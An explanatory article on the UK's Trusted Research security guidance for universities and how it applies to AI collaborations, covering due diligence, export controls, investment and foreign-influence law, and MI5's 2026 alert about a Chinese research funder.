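# Trusted Research: MI5 and NPSA guidance for UK universities, and how it applies to AI research

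## What Trusted Research is and why it began in 2019

Trusted Research is the British government's security advice to academics who work with partners abroad. It covers how a foreign state might obtain or misuse university research, and what precautions researchers can take before and during a collaboration. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, publishes it jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They address it to researchers, university staff and funding organisations on the campaign's home page, *Trusted Research*.

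The advice is based on the assumption that international work will continue. According to the same page, about 60% of UK research outputs in 2021 had an international co-author. Collaborations with China grew by 34.7% between 2018 and 2021, compared with 8.2% for the United States and 8.9% for Germany. Foreign sources also provided £1.39 billion of UK universities' £8.2 billion research income in 2017-18. The government wants academics to choose and manage their foreign partners more carefully, but has said repeatedly that it does not want them to stop collaborating internationally.

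### The bodies behind the advice

Besides investigating spies and terrorists, MI5 advises organisations on how to make themselves harder to attack. When Trusted Research began, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) did this advisory work. Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said in a speech that CPNI answered to him and worked closely with the NCSC (MI5, 2022). He said CPNI hoped to reach ten times as many organisations, well beyond critical national infrastructure, and would probably need a new name. The NPSA replaced it in 2023.

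The change of name has led to a common mistake about who created the guidance. The University of Bath's *Trusted Research guidance*, for example, says the NPSA and the NCSC created it in 2019, four years before the NPSA existed. The error probably spread through NPSA's *Implementation*, a 2024 pack of ready-made text for university websites, which contains the same sentence. The UK government's 2021 announcement, *Dedicated government team to protect researchers' work from hostile activity*, correctly states that CPNI and the NCSC launched the campaign. Older university policies are therefore likely to name CPNI where current ones name the NPSA.

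### The launch and the first threat assessment

The guidance was available by mid-September 2019. On 18 September the NCSC published its first threat assessment specifically for universities, and its press release referred readers to Trusted Research for practical measures. The original booklet, CPNI's *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics*, cites the assessment.

The NCSC's assessment, *The cyber threat to Universities*, said that criminals would "probably" cause universities the most evident disruption. Ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, had disabled services at several UK universities in June 2018. A year earlier, an American university had paid $1.9 million to a fraudster posing as its construction contractor. State espionage, however, was likely to do greater long-term damage by lowering the value of research (especially in science and engineering),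 deterring investors and eroding the UK's lead in knowledge. The NCSC thought it highly likely that states spied to gain an advantage for themselves, and that harm to the UK was a side effect.

The launch press release put universities' losses from cyber crime in the first half of 2018 at £145 million. However, the assessment attributes that figure to the trade body UK Finance, as an estimate of losses across the whole UK, in a passage on email payment fraud.

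The NCSC also judged that states probably used cyber attacks instead of, or together with, research partnerships, seconded students and direct investment. It saw a "realistic possibility" that attacks on universities would increase if the government scrutinised foreign investment more closely, because states would seek another way in. If that is right, a university gains little by securing only its network or checking only its contracts. Trusted Research therefore covers both.

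### What had worried the government before 2019

The best-documented cases were Iranian. Between 2013 and 2017 the Mabna Institute targeted the accounts of more than 100,000 professors worldwide, and universities lost over 30 terabytes of data and intellectual property. In August 2018 researchers found more than 300 fake websites and login pages imitating 76 universities in 14 countries, including the UK. Many of the pages copied library systems. Victims who entered a password were sent to the real university site and might notice nothing.

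Universities did not seem very alarmed. The NCSC cited a 2018 survey of college and university security staff by Jisc, which runs the sector's computer network. Only one response mentioned state activity as a worry. The NCSC also found that awareness of the risks in foreign collaboration and funding varied between universities, as did their scrutiny of investment offers.

CPNI's anonymous examples concern disorganisation more than spying. One university discovered that a significant proportion of its agreements with overseas institutions should have had export licences, so it paused some of the programmes and ended others. Another found that a large number of people it had never recorded as staff had access to its buildings and network. Many were visiting researchers who had approached individual academics informally, funded themselves and not obtained the right visas. CPNI dated both discoveries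 to 2019 in a later web edition.

A month after the assessment appeared, a minister and a Foreign Office official explained the campaign to MPs, as recorded in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019). Kate White, the Foreign Office's director for Asia-Pacific, said officials had heard anecdotal reports of pressure on academics for years and had followed the debate about it in Australia. In June 2019 the Foreign Office's chief scientific adviser had met 30 pro-vice-chancellors, the deputies to university heads, to discuss security. White said the campaign aimed to stop universities from entering partnerships naively. Heather Wheeler, the minister responsible for Asia, described it as a precaution against future risks. When asked about foreign agents exploiting joint research at UK universities, Wheeler said no such case had reached her.

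In 2019 there was strong public evidence of password theft but little evidence of the abuse of collaborations, which is what most of the guidance is about. The government may well have had secret evidence, but universities had to take that on trust when deciding how much effort to make.

### Its purpose and its definition of a hostile state

CPNI said the purpose of Trusted Research was to support "the integrity of the system of international research collaboration". The underlying concern is that a state that joins a research project gets access to the experts, the computer network and the results without having to steal them. The researcher may lose the chance to publish first, the university may lose the confidence of sponsors who entrusted it with data, and the work may end up with a foreign army or police force. CPNI regarded applied research as especially exposed because it is closer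 to use. It also said that most research has no sensitive application and will cause no concern.

A hostile state, in CPNI's definition, is one that meets two conditions: its democratic and ethical values are "different from our own", and its strategic intent "is hostile to the UK". CPNI listed what such a state may want:

- economic advantage, and in particular a research base that will give it a military and technological lead over other countries
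- the survival of its regime, which means preventing dissent and political opposition at home
- the use of its technology against its own people to keep that regime stable.

The third aim explains why the guidance covers surveillance and repression as well as weapons. The definition is harder to apply because CPNI supplied no test of strategic intent and in places dropped that condition. For example, its advice on staff working overseas applies to any country with different democratic and ethical values. CPNI also softened the language in the later web edition, changing many references from "hostile state actor" to "state actor".

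CPNI did not call any particular country hostile in the 2019 booklet. The booklet mentions China and Russia because both were under arms embargoes, Iran because of the library thefts, and North Korea in a story about two students on a cyber security course. The web edition, which dates from after January 2022, also has no list of hostile states, but it describes foreign law in more detail. It warns that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows the intelligence agencies to compel Chinese organisations and individuals to help them, and that Russia's security service can monitor communications through equipment that every telecoms operator there must install.

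CPNI gave no reason for this restraint. A commentary on the higher education site Wonkhe, *Building secure research partnerships with China*, describes the approach as "country agnostic" and suggests that abandoning it would cause diplomatic problems. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's view. Someone therefore has to judge the particular institution and project, because the partner's country alone does not settle the matter.

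Trusted Research is advice and has no legal force. In its disclaimer, CPNI described the booklet as general guidance that readers should not rely on, and recommended taking professional advice before acting. The NPSA's 2024 pack also leaves institutions to draw their own conclusions. Some of the rules the guidance refers to, such as export controls and data protection law, are binding, and breaking them can be a crime. Departing from Trusted Research is not in itself illegal, but a university may find the decision hard to defend if the partnership goes wrong.

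The advice comes in versions for academia, for senior leaders and for industry, with a further guide to working and attending conferences abroad.

### Where AI comes in

CPNI did not mention artificial intelligence in the 2019 booklet or in the later web edition. AI research still comes within the advice because CPNI considered the guidance particularly relevant to science and engineering subjects, dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military or security uses), emerging technologies and commercially sensitive research. A good deal of AI research fits all four descriptions.

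The booklet's closest example to AI is a case about facial recognition. A British university agrees to work on the technology with an overseas university, which offers significant funding and sponsors two research fellows. The British university does in-depth due diligence, covering finances and export controls. A year later, a newspaper reports that the partner has been helping its country's military and police with surveillance and the repression of dissent. The details were already well publicised, and the university had apparently missed them even though an internet search would have found them.

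Training material from March 2025 explicitly mentions AI. One of NPSA and NCSC's *Implementation Scenario Videos*, which they describe as drawing on real events, follows a postdoctoral researcher, funded by a UK police force, who uses AI to identify criminality and terrorism in CCTV footage. The researcher agrees to share developments and data with a professor overseas, and uploads bulk personal data from the police to a platform built by the professor's university. A newspaper then alleges that the overseas university has supplied police in its own country with AI for surveillance of minority groups. The researcher tries to remove the data but is locked out of the account. The police force withdraws its funding from several projects at the British university, including this one.

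Some in the field find this insufficient. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* summarises a study of AI research security by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Sam Williams, a research student, blamed conflicts between security and academic freedom on unclear guidance and on the difficulty of predicting how dual-use technology will be used. The study's recommendations include regular government guidance, with support from the NPSA, on which foreign institutions are high-risk, which would supply some of the names that Trusted Research leaves out.

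### MI5 in public

MI5's leaders have been much blunter than the written guidance. On 6 July 2022 McCallum and Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, spoke about China to business and academic leaders at MI5's headquarters. It was the first time the heads of the two agencies had shared a public platform. McCallum said that anyone involved in cutting-edge technology, AI or advanced research probably had know-how of interest to the Chinese Communist Party, and he recommended Trusted Research among other campaigns. By then MI5 was running seven times as many investigations into Chinese activity of concern as in 2018. The UK had also tightened its vetting of foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects, and more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left.

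McCallum limited the charge to the Party and certain parts of the Chinese state, and said the presence of almost 150,000 Chinese students in British universities was in almost all cases good for both sides. One of his examples involved no spying. Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm, agreed to transfer technology to a Chinese company in three stages. After making the first payment of £3 million and receiving some further know-how, the Chinese company abandoned the deal, and in 2020 Smith's Harlow went into administration. CPNI had described the same danger to academics, in which a partner acquires what it wants by agreement.

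In April 2024 McCallum and the head of the NCSC briefed the vice-chancellors, or heads, of 24 universities. The Record, a cyber security news site, identified them as the Russell Group of leading universities. An internal government review had concluded that foreign states were targeting sensitive research. The UK government's press release, *Government to launch new consultation to protect UK universities from security threats*, named no country but listed the main concerns as the loss of intellectual property, research with both civilian and military uses, and dependence on foreign investment. Ministers promised measures that would affect only a small proportion of academic work.

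Leaders from over 70 universities attended the next briefing, in February 2026, which had a different emphasis. The UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* puts attempts to shape or censor research and teaching first among the threats. McCallum described how hostile actors use professional networking sites and offers of money to cultivate staff and students.

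MPs had asked for this wider view within two months of the launch. In *A cautious embrace* (2019), the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee said the Foreign Office was concentrating on theft and the risks of joint research, which was "not enough" to protect academic freedom from financial, political or diplomatic pressure. The committee had heard that a Chinese embassy had persuaded one university to drop a speaker, and that a vice-chancellor, also under embassy pressure, had asked a senior academic to keep quiet about Chinese politics for a time.

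In 2019, CPNI addressed interference only in a short passage, which warned that a university too dependent on one funder might come under pressure over free speech. The government covered interference more fully in 2026, in separate guidance for staff and students. Trusted Research is still mainly about keeping research and intellectual property from people who should not have them.

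## How to assess a proposed AI collaboration

A researcher can assess an offer of joint work in six steps, listed below in the order the questions usually come up. After each step, the researcher can proceed, proceed with safeguards, escalate (refer the matter to someone more senior or expert) or decline. CPNI supplied questions but no scores or thresholds. It suggested that ethics committees or university governance boards weigh the risks when a researcher has concerns.

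The legal duties described after the six steps apply whatever conclusion the researcher reaches.

### Is the work sensitive?

CPNI told researchers to start by identifying the "crown jewels" of their work, meaning the parts they value most. They then consider whether the work:

- could have military as well as civilian uses
- could help another government with surveillance or repression
- might lead to a patent or a product
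- involves personal or commercially confidential data
- is likely to need an export licence.

CPNI thought the researcher, as the expert, was usually best placed to judge whether research could have a military use. This is difficult for AI because almost any useful method could have one. For example, a technique for shrinking an image classifier works as well on a military drone as on a farm drone. CPNI did not say how likely or how close a military use must be before it matters.

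A sensible reading of the guidance is that the assessment should depend on how close the project itself comes to a worrying use. Theoretical work on why neural networks generalise can normally proceed. A general method with an obvious military use needs safeguards, and a system built to track people from the air should go to the university's research security staff before the group shares anything.

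### Who is the partner, and who is behind it?

Universities already check whether a funder is solvent and honest. CPNI asked them to look into ethical and national security concerns too, including the partner's relationship with its state and armed forces, its earlier research, and freedom and the rule of law in its country. It recommended searching the internet and checking the US list of entities under export restrictions, the UN sanctions list, and published indexes of corruption and freedom.

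Some universities give more specific advice. York St John University's *Research security* page suggests searching for the institution's name with "controversy", "military" and "security". A due diligence form from Northumbria University recommends using more than one search engine and reading several pages of results. Staff who tick "yes" to any concern must contact their local Trusted Research expert. In its *Trusted Research checklists*, Imperial College London asks why the partner wants to work with this particular group, and what knowledge, technology or people it would gain access to.

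If the partner is a company, the check has to cover the whole ownership structure, including any parent abroad. NPSA and NCSC also advise researchers to check the partner's funding sources and to repeat the search during the project. Knowing the partner personally doesn't replace these checks. In one NPSA and NCSC scenario video, a postdoctoral researcher wants to work on graphene with a former PhD supervisor overseas. Before the two exchange any data, staff at the researcher's university find that the research needs an export licence and that the supervisor's university is under UK sanctions, so the researcher looks for another partner.

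Warning signs include military work in the same field, an owner nobody can identify, and a history of disputes over stolen intellectual property. A defence contract in a distant department may be manageable with safeguards, but one in the partner's own laboratory is a reason to escalate. If sanctions prohibit the work, the university must decline. CPNI set no rule for the cases in between. For complex ones, NPSA's *Implementation Roundtable Exercise* recommends asking the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT).

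### Does the offer conflict with existing commitments?

CPNI advised researchers to tell existing sponsors about new commitments. If two sponsors' interests overlap, researchers can give the new project a different focus, or keep the sponsors' data, network access and sometimes staff separate. One university CPNI described met its long-term sponsors about once a quarter and always discussed security, including staff changes and visiting fellows.

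Research can usually proceed with safeguards when everyone knows about an overlap, but secrecy is more serious. In another NPSA and NCSC video, a genome-editing researcher with UK government funding accepts money and laboratory space from the British subsidiary of an overseas company, after a senior employee says there is no need to tell the university. The government funder finds out and withdraws its grant, and the company then offers money for a new project on enhancing human physical and cognitive performance. NPSA and NCSC treat a request to hide an affiliation, or a claim that no contract is necessary, as a red flag. The researcher should decline such an offer and report it.

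### What does the contract give away?

The contract should state who owns the intellectual property each side brings, who owns what the project produces, and how each side may use both. It should also cover where information is stored, which country's law governs the agreement and what happens when it ends. CPNI warned researchers not to assume that an overseas partner will handle compliance with its own country's laws.

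CPNI said researchers can "both publish and protect". They should look for patentable results before submitting a paper or speaking at a conference, and agree early with sponsors how to handle sensitive material.

A short delay to publication for a patent application is easy to accept. An open-ended veto over publication, or a right to pass the results to unnamed third parties, is a reason to renegotiate with help from the technology transfer office. If the partner refuses to change these terms, the university should decline the collaboration.

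### What will the partner be able to reach?

CPNI's rule was to give access only to people with a valid need. In an AI project, that includes access to the laboratory, training data, source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and accounts on the university's computers. A separate code repository and accounts that expire when the project ends are simple safeguards. A partner that wants a general network account, or raw data the project does not need, should have to explain why.

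It also matters whose computers hold the work. In the CCTV case described earlier, the British researcher lost control of police data by putting it on the partner's platform. NPSA and NCSC suggest first asking the IT department, which may recommend keeping the data on the university's own network. But once a partner has copied a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them.

### Visitors, travel and conferences

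The host should know a visitor's background and continuing obligations, make sure the university has a record of the visit, and check the visa. CPNI applied this to short stays as well.

Before travelling, researchers should decide what they can and cannot discuss, and take a "clean" laptop if the university provides one. NPSA and NCSC give the example of a professor of advanced materials who lectures overseas. An official from the host country's science ministry asks for a private meeting and says the ministry wants to replicate the professor's research and facilities. The professor agrees to advise on improving the ministry's facilities, for expenses and an initial £5,000. After a voluntary disclosure, the professor has to meet HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces export controls. Researchers can give an ordinary lecture once they have checked its content, but they should refer any unexpected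 offer of paid advice to the university before replying.

Some risks are outside the traveller's control. In another video, a semiconductor researcher goes home on a business trip, and the government there tells them they cannot return to the UK. Two weeks later, the university finds that someone has used the researcher's login to download sensitive data from the same location. It cannot tell whether the researcher did this willingly, acted under pressure or had their password stolen.

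### What the law requires

Four legal regimes matter most for AI collaborations, and clearance under one does not count as clearance under another. Sanctions and data protection law also apply.

| Regime | What triggers it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad, or sending other items for certain military or weapons uses | The exporter obtains a licence first |
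| Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) | A national of a non-exempt country takes up postgraduate study or research in a listed sensitive subject | The person obtains a certificate before starting |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company, or of an asset such as software or know-how | The buyer must notify the government of some company acquisitions; for other deals notification is voluntary |
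| Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS) | A foreign power directs political influence activity in the UK, or a specified power directs a wider range of activities | Whoever makes the arrangement registers it |

Export controls cover knowledge as well as objects. Sending an email, making a video call, giving a colleague abroad a login or taking a laptop abroad can all count as exports. NPSA and NCSC say a breach can lead to a fine or up to ten years in prison. The Department for Business and Trade's online tool for checking the control lists is designed mainly for goods, so researchers who want to share code should ask their research office. Work derived from American technology may also need clearance under US law.

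The controls on listed technology have two important exemptions. One is for information in the public domain, meaning information available without restriction. The other is for basic scientific research, which the control lists define as work done principally to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles and not directed mainly at a practical aim. A project to make a classifier run on a drone would probably not qualify. CPNI's booklet also listed research that "is to be published" as exempt, but this is looser than the legal definition, so researchers should not rely on an intention to publish.

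The Foreign Office runs ATAS, and whether a person needs clearance depends on their nationality, subject and level of study or research. Nationals of EU countries, the United States and a few other states are exempt. ATAS does not cover partners who stay abroad. The Russell Group told MPs in 2026 that waits for clearance had led large British companies to withdraw from joint projects.

Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can examine a deal and block it. Regulations made in 2021 define AI as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data by automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. Within that definition, notification is compulsory only for the purchase of large stakes in companies that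 use AI to identify or track objects, people or events, or for advanced robotics or cyber security. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definition, so a university forming a spin-out company should check the wording in force. A licence of code or weights is an asset deal, which does not require notification, but ministers can still call it in for review.

The Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025) explains the scheme's two tiers for universities. The political tier covers every foreign power except Ireland. For example, if a foreign ministry funds a study on condition that the researchers lobby a British minister, they have 28 days to register. Academics do not need to register research under this tier if they have full control over its conclusions.

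The enhanced tier applies only to foreign powers and organisations that the UK government has specified. Registration is due within 10 days and before the work starts, and failure to comply can lead to up to five years in prison. In one Home Office example, a specified power gives a university a grant for a project on AI in healthcare. The university must register because the money comes with a direction to do that project, even if the power paid only part of the cost. A gift for medical research in general would not count. A grant from a university controlled by a specified foreign government would not count either, unless the UK government has also specified that university or the foreign government is directing the work.

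By mid-2026 the enhanced tier covered only powers and organisations from Russia and Iran, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) page. China may be added, but a minister said in October 2025 that the government had made no decision, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025). In March 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the government was considering adding certain Chinese state-owned entities. A university with a Chinese state partner should therefore check the list again before signing.

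### The Manchester licence

The first deal that ministers blocked under the National Security and Investment Act was a licence agreement with the University of Manchester. It would have let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company use the university's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to develop, make and sell products. The sensor processes images itself and outputs the results instead of the raw pictures. The university had suggested uses in robotics, virtual reality, cars, toys and surveillance, according to UKTN's *UK blocks University of Manchester robot vision deal with Chinese firm* (2022).

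The business secretary prohibited the transfer on 20 July 2022. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) explains briefly that the technology had dual-use applications, that someone could use it to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security, and that transferring it to the company would create this risk. The researchers had already predicted "both civilian and military applications" for this kind of navigation technology in a funding proposal, which the law firm Alston & Bird quoted in *Sending a signal* (2022).

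Manchester said it had followed its internal processes and referred the agreement to the government voluntarily. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explained in *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) that the university had no duty to refer it, because the licence was an asset deal. The referral worked as the guidance intends, because ministers saw the deal before the technology left. Other universities can learn less from the decision itself, because the department published nothing about the company's owners or any military links. They cannot tell how much the buyer's identity mattered.

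In January 2023 the department kept the block but allowed Manchester to share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed (*Publication of notice of final order variation*, 2023). The Russell Group has since asked the government to explain its decisions more fully when it blocks research activity. It also says some blocked technology is "left on a shelf" because no British investor steps in.

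### How a drone project went wrong

A scenario video from NPSA and NCSC shows what can happen when a university checks a similar deal less thoroughly. A research associate designs a drone to track endangered species in extreme weather. The British subsidiary of an overseas technology company offers to invest in a spin-out, saying it will sell the drone to makers of wildlife and sports documentaries. The associate knows the drone could also track people, and researches the subsidiary. The results are reassuring, so the university's technology transfer office helps set up the spin-out, which gives the company exclusive licensing rights.

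After a year of further development, the country where the parent company is based produces a military drone with almost the same appearance and capabilities. The company denies any involvement and soon ends the agreement.

The associate was right to ask about military use but had researched only the British subsidiary. NPSA and NCSC say the check should have covered the overseas parent and its funders, and that the university could have notified the government voluntarily. It is unclear from the video whether the company passed on the design. Either way, an exclusive licence would have left the university with little control over the design.

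### An invented example

In this invented case, an overseas state university offers a British computer vision group £350,000 over two years to develop image recognition efficient enough to run on a small drone's processor. The stated purpose is to survey crops. The partner wants the code, the trained weights and an exclusive licence, and will send a researcher for six months. The university's country is not on the enhanced tier of FIRS, and the university is not under sanctions.

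The work is sensitive because a reconnaissance drone needs the same efficiency, so the group tells the research office before replying. The group looks up the partner's laboratory and finds years of publications on agriculture and no visible military work, although the partner university's aerospace department has defence contracts. The group asks who else would receive the results and keeps the answer on file. One member has a grant from a British drone company, so the group informs the company and keeps the company's code out of the project.

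The university refuses the exclusive licence and instead offers a licence limited to crop surveys, with no transfer to third parties and a right to publish. The group sets up a separate repository and trains the model only on images of crops. The visitor obtains an ATAS certificate if needed and gets access only to this project. The group's staff take clean laptops on the return visit.

The research office checks the code against the export control lists before the first technical call, since the practical aim probably rules out the basic research exemption. The licence is an asset deal like Manchester's, so the university considers notifying the government voluntarily. FIRS does not apply, because no foreign power is directing political activity and the country is not on the enhanced tier. If the export check raises no problem, the group can proceed with safeguards.

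The assessment changes if the head of the partner's laboratory also runs a drone institute for the country's air force. The code and the contract are the same, but the restriction to crop surveys now depends on a promise from someone whose other employer has an obvious use for the model. The group should stop sharing unpublished material and escalate the case. The university can then ask RCAT for advice and ask the government's Export Control Joint Unit about military end use. If the partner still insists on receiving working code and weights, the university should decline.

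### Published methods, code and weights

If the group in the example turned down the money but still published its method, the air force could read it. AI researchers often release code and weights with a paper, and anyone they would refuse as a partner can download them. For open work, checking partners mainly protects what isn't made public, such as unpublished data, failed attempts and personal help in adapting a model to a new task.

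CPNI said that researchers often protect their ideas by publishing first, but may want to hold back parts with a sensitive application. It did not say how to apply this to AI. Releasing a model's weights should be a separate decision from publishing the paper, because a user can run a trained model without the data or skill needed to build it. A group might publish the method and a general model but withhold the version it tuned for drones.

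The public domain exemption covers only material that is already available without restriction, so sending a private draft or unreleased weights to a partner abroad may need a licence, and so may releasing controlled technology for the first time. Careful people may disagree about what to share within those legal limits. The researcher and the university should decide before the upload and write down their reasons.

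## When the real funder is hidden: MI5's alert of September 2026

Researchers can assess a funder only if they know who it is. On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an Espionage Alert saying that the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) was paying for academic research on behalf of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. According to MI5, more than 100 academics with links to the UK had contributed to CGTRI's projects, and some may not have known CGTRI was involved.

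The alert was the first that MI5 had independently published, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Earlier alerts included a November 2025 warning to lawmakers about Chinese agents posing as headhunters. Until September 2026, the security services had usually spoken privately to universities' senior leaders and research managers, according to Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), which concluded that this approach had not worked well enough this time.

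### What MI5 alleged

MI5 said that CGTRI's "primary purpose" was to fund academic research that directly improves the MSS's technical capability for espionage. MI5 listed AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography among the topics, according to *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder* (Jones, 2026).

Steganography hides information inside an ordinary file or object. A digital photograph, for example, stores the colour of each pixel as numbers. Someone can change the last digit of many of those numbers to carry a message, and the picture will look the same. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide it, whereas steganography hides that there is a message at all, which is useful to a spy reporting from abroad. It also has innocent uses, such as marking images to show who owns them.

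AsiaOne calls the 100 academics "UK-based", but MI5's term was "UK-linked", which could include someone who works abroad and holds a British affiliation. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reports that they all contributed "unknowingly", but MI5 said only that many institutions and individuals had dealt with CGTRI in good faith, and that in some cases academics may not have known who was funding the work.

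### How the money reached the research

MI5 described the projects as "funded by MSS via CGTRI" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans*). Some British academics and universities dealt directly with CGTRI. *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (China Money Network, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, describes grants to British universities and honours given to some academics. Those who dealt with CGTRI knew its name, but MI5 said its links to the MSS were "obfuscated".

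Others joined a project run by a Chinese institution that had funding from CGTRI. The British academic might see only the Chinese university's name on the agreement. They might also receive no money, and contribute code, ideas or part of a joint paper.

CGTRI was harder to spot because its name is unremarkable and English translations of it vary. MI5 said that some people translate it as the China Academy of General Technology (CAGT), and gave the Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院. Times Higher Education describes CGTRI as part of a state-owned conglomerate, although other reports do not mention this. If this is correct, anyone who looked CGTRI up may have taken it for the research arm of an ordinary state company.

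The reports do not say how much CGTRI spent, which Chinese universities it used, or how many of the 100 academics dealt with it directly.

### What MI5 told universities to do

MI5 strongly advised universities to review any current or planned collaboration with CGTRI immediately. It advised academics to establish the "ultimate funding source" of any research collaboration with a Chinese institution. For new projects, it recommended consulting RCAT and the Trusted Research guidance, and taking independent legal advice. It also told anyone who continued with CGTRI-funded research to take their own legal advice.

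Dan Jarvis, the security minister, went further and wrote to all university vice-chancellors, telling them that academics should "end all arrangements" with CGTRI, as ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports. A university that finds a connection through MI5's review should therefore expect to end it.

To trace the ultimate funder, a researcher has to ask about more than the contract, because the Chinese partner may be using several grants, including ones held by individual staff or students. The researcher can ask for a written list of these grants and compare it with the funders the partner thanks in recent papers. Searches should cover both English names, both abbreviations and the Chinese characters. A second check is worthwhile when a joint paper is ready to submit, because the draft acknowledgements may include a funder that nobody mentioned earlier.

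### Sections 3 and 17 of the National Security Act

MI5 drew attention to two offences in the National Security Act 2023. Section 3 makes it an offence for a person to do something likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service, if they know or "ought reasonably to know" that it is likely to do so (Stan (2026), in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). The assistance must relate to the service's activities in the UK, or to activities elsewhere that damage the UK's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, a fine or both.

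Section 17 applies to people who obtain, accept or keep a material benefit, such as money, that comes directly or indirectly from a foreign intelligence service, if they know or ought reasonably to know its source. The Act makes exceptions, including one for reasonable payment for lawful goods or services.

A British co-author who received nothing from CGTRI would be unlikely to commit an offence under section 17, but could still commit one under section 3 by helping with the work. An academic who accepted a cash prize might commit an offence under section 17 even if they contributed little to the research.

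### How publication changed the legal position

It is enough for a prosecutor to prove that an academic ought reasonably to have known about the MSS, even if the academic did not actually know. In an invented case that shows the alert's effect, a British lecturer works with a Chinese university on hiding data in images, and CGTRI funds the Chinese side.

Suppose the lecturer saw CGTRI's name in a draft paper in spring 2026. Without some other warning, the lecturer had little reason to connect it with the MSS, and a prosecutor would have struggled to show otherwise. The lecturer's legal position is much worse if they see the same name in November and carry on, because by then MI5 has publicly linked CGTRI to the MSS, the national press has reported the link, and the minister has written to the head of the lecturer's university.

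Wonkhe's claim that anyone engaged in research supported by CGTRI can now be said to be in this position is too broad. The lecturer may have read the alert and still not know that CGTRI is funding this project, because the Chinese partner has mentioned only its own university. The test under the Act is what people ought to have known given other matters known to them, so a court would look at what the lecturer had seen and been told. A lecturer who asked about the funding and kept a plausible written answer would be much better placed than one who read MI5's advice and did not ask, or who accepted an evasive reply.

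Publishing the alert did not make earlier work criminal. Whether work that ended in August 2026 was criminal depends on what the person knew, or ought to have known, at the time. However, sending new data to the partner in October is a new act, even if the university signed the agreement years before. In any prosecution, the Crown would also have to prove that the work was likely to assist the MSS, and MI5's statement in the alert would not prove this on its own.

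### The replies

China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said it had formally protested. It also said that collaboration between British universities and China was voluntary, lawful and beneficial to both sides (McDonogh, 2026, *MI5 issues rare security alert accusing China of espionage*). In the statements quoted in the press, the embassy did not explain what CGTRI is or where its money comes from.

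Universities UK, which represents 142 institutions, said they took their responsibilities for research and national security "extremely seriously". Wonkhe thought it very unlikely that any university would deliberately work for a foreign intelligence service, but saw a failure to gather information and carry out due diligence.

Wonkhe also pointed out that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations. Each university therefore has to search its own records for projects involving a given Chinese laboratory, and those records may omit informal work between individual academics. Even a complete database might not help, because tracing who ultimately funds an overseas partner is very hard. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 provides for England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, to monitor some overseas funding, but that part of the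 Act was not in force when MI5 published the alert. It also concerns threats to free speech, so it might not have covered a research grant to a university in China.

### Developments since the alert

On 9 October, within nine days of the alert, the Sheffield Tribune, a local news site, reported that it had found three CGTRI-funded papers connected to a professor in the city (Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*). Papers already in print by then almost certainly describe work finished before the alert. Co-authorship does not show that the professor knew about the funding, let alone about the MSS.

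Much of the political argument has been about resources. *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that MPs and research managers called for tougher security measures and more money to guard against espionage. The headline points to a problem for the government, since a university short of money has less reason to question a generous funder.

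On 2 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *China and the UK economy* (2026), which includes a section on research collaboration. One chapter heading reads that the government "has no operational China framework". The same day, Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) reported MPs' view that the slow system was making cautious universities give up potentially valuable collaborations. On this view, better-resourced official advice would help universities accept good offers as well as refuse bad ones.

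### What MI5 asserted and what it published

MI5 asserted that CGTRI exists mainly to serve the MSS, that more than 100 UK-linked academics contributed to its projects, and that this work supports Chinese espionage. In the passages that the press quoted, MI5 did not name any academic, university or project, or explain how it had linked CGTRI to the MSS. According to China Money Network's summary, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence. MI5 does not appear to have published that evidence.

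The Sheffield papers provide some independent support, because they suggest that CGTRI funded research involving a British academic. They do not show who was behind CGTRI or whether the MSS used the results. MI5 and the embassy disagree on those points, and outsiders cannot check MI5's claims. The claims still deserve considerable weight, because MI5 has access to secret intelligence and would damage its standing with universities if it accused the wrong body.

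A university can act before it knows whether MI5 is right about CGTRI. Stopping work unnecessarily would lose it a project, but continuing if MI5 is right may help a foreign intelligence service and expose the university's staff to prosecution.

### Which checks could have found the funder

Before the alert, a university had to find out both that CGTRI was paying for the project and that the MSS was behind CGTRI. The usual checks could have helped much more with the first than with the second.

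| Check | Could it show that CGTRI was paying? | Could it show that the MSS was behind CGTRI? |
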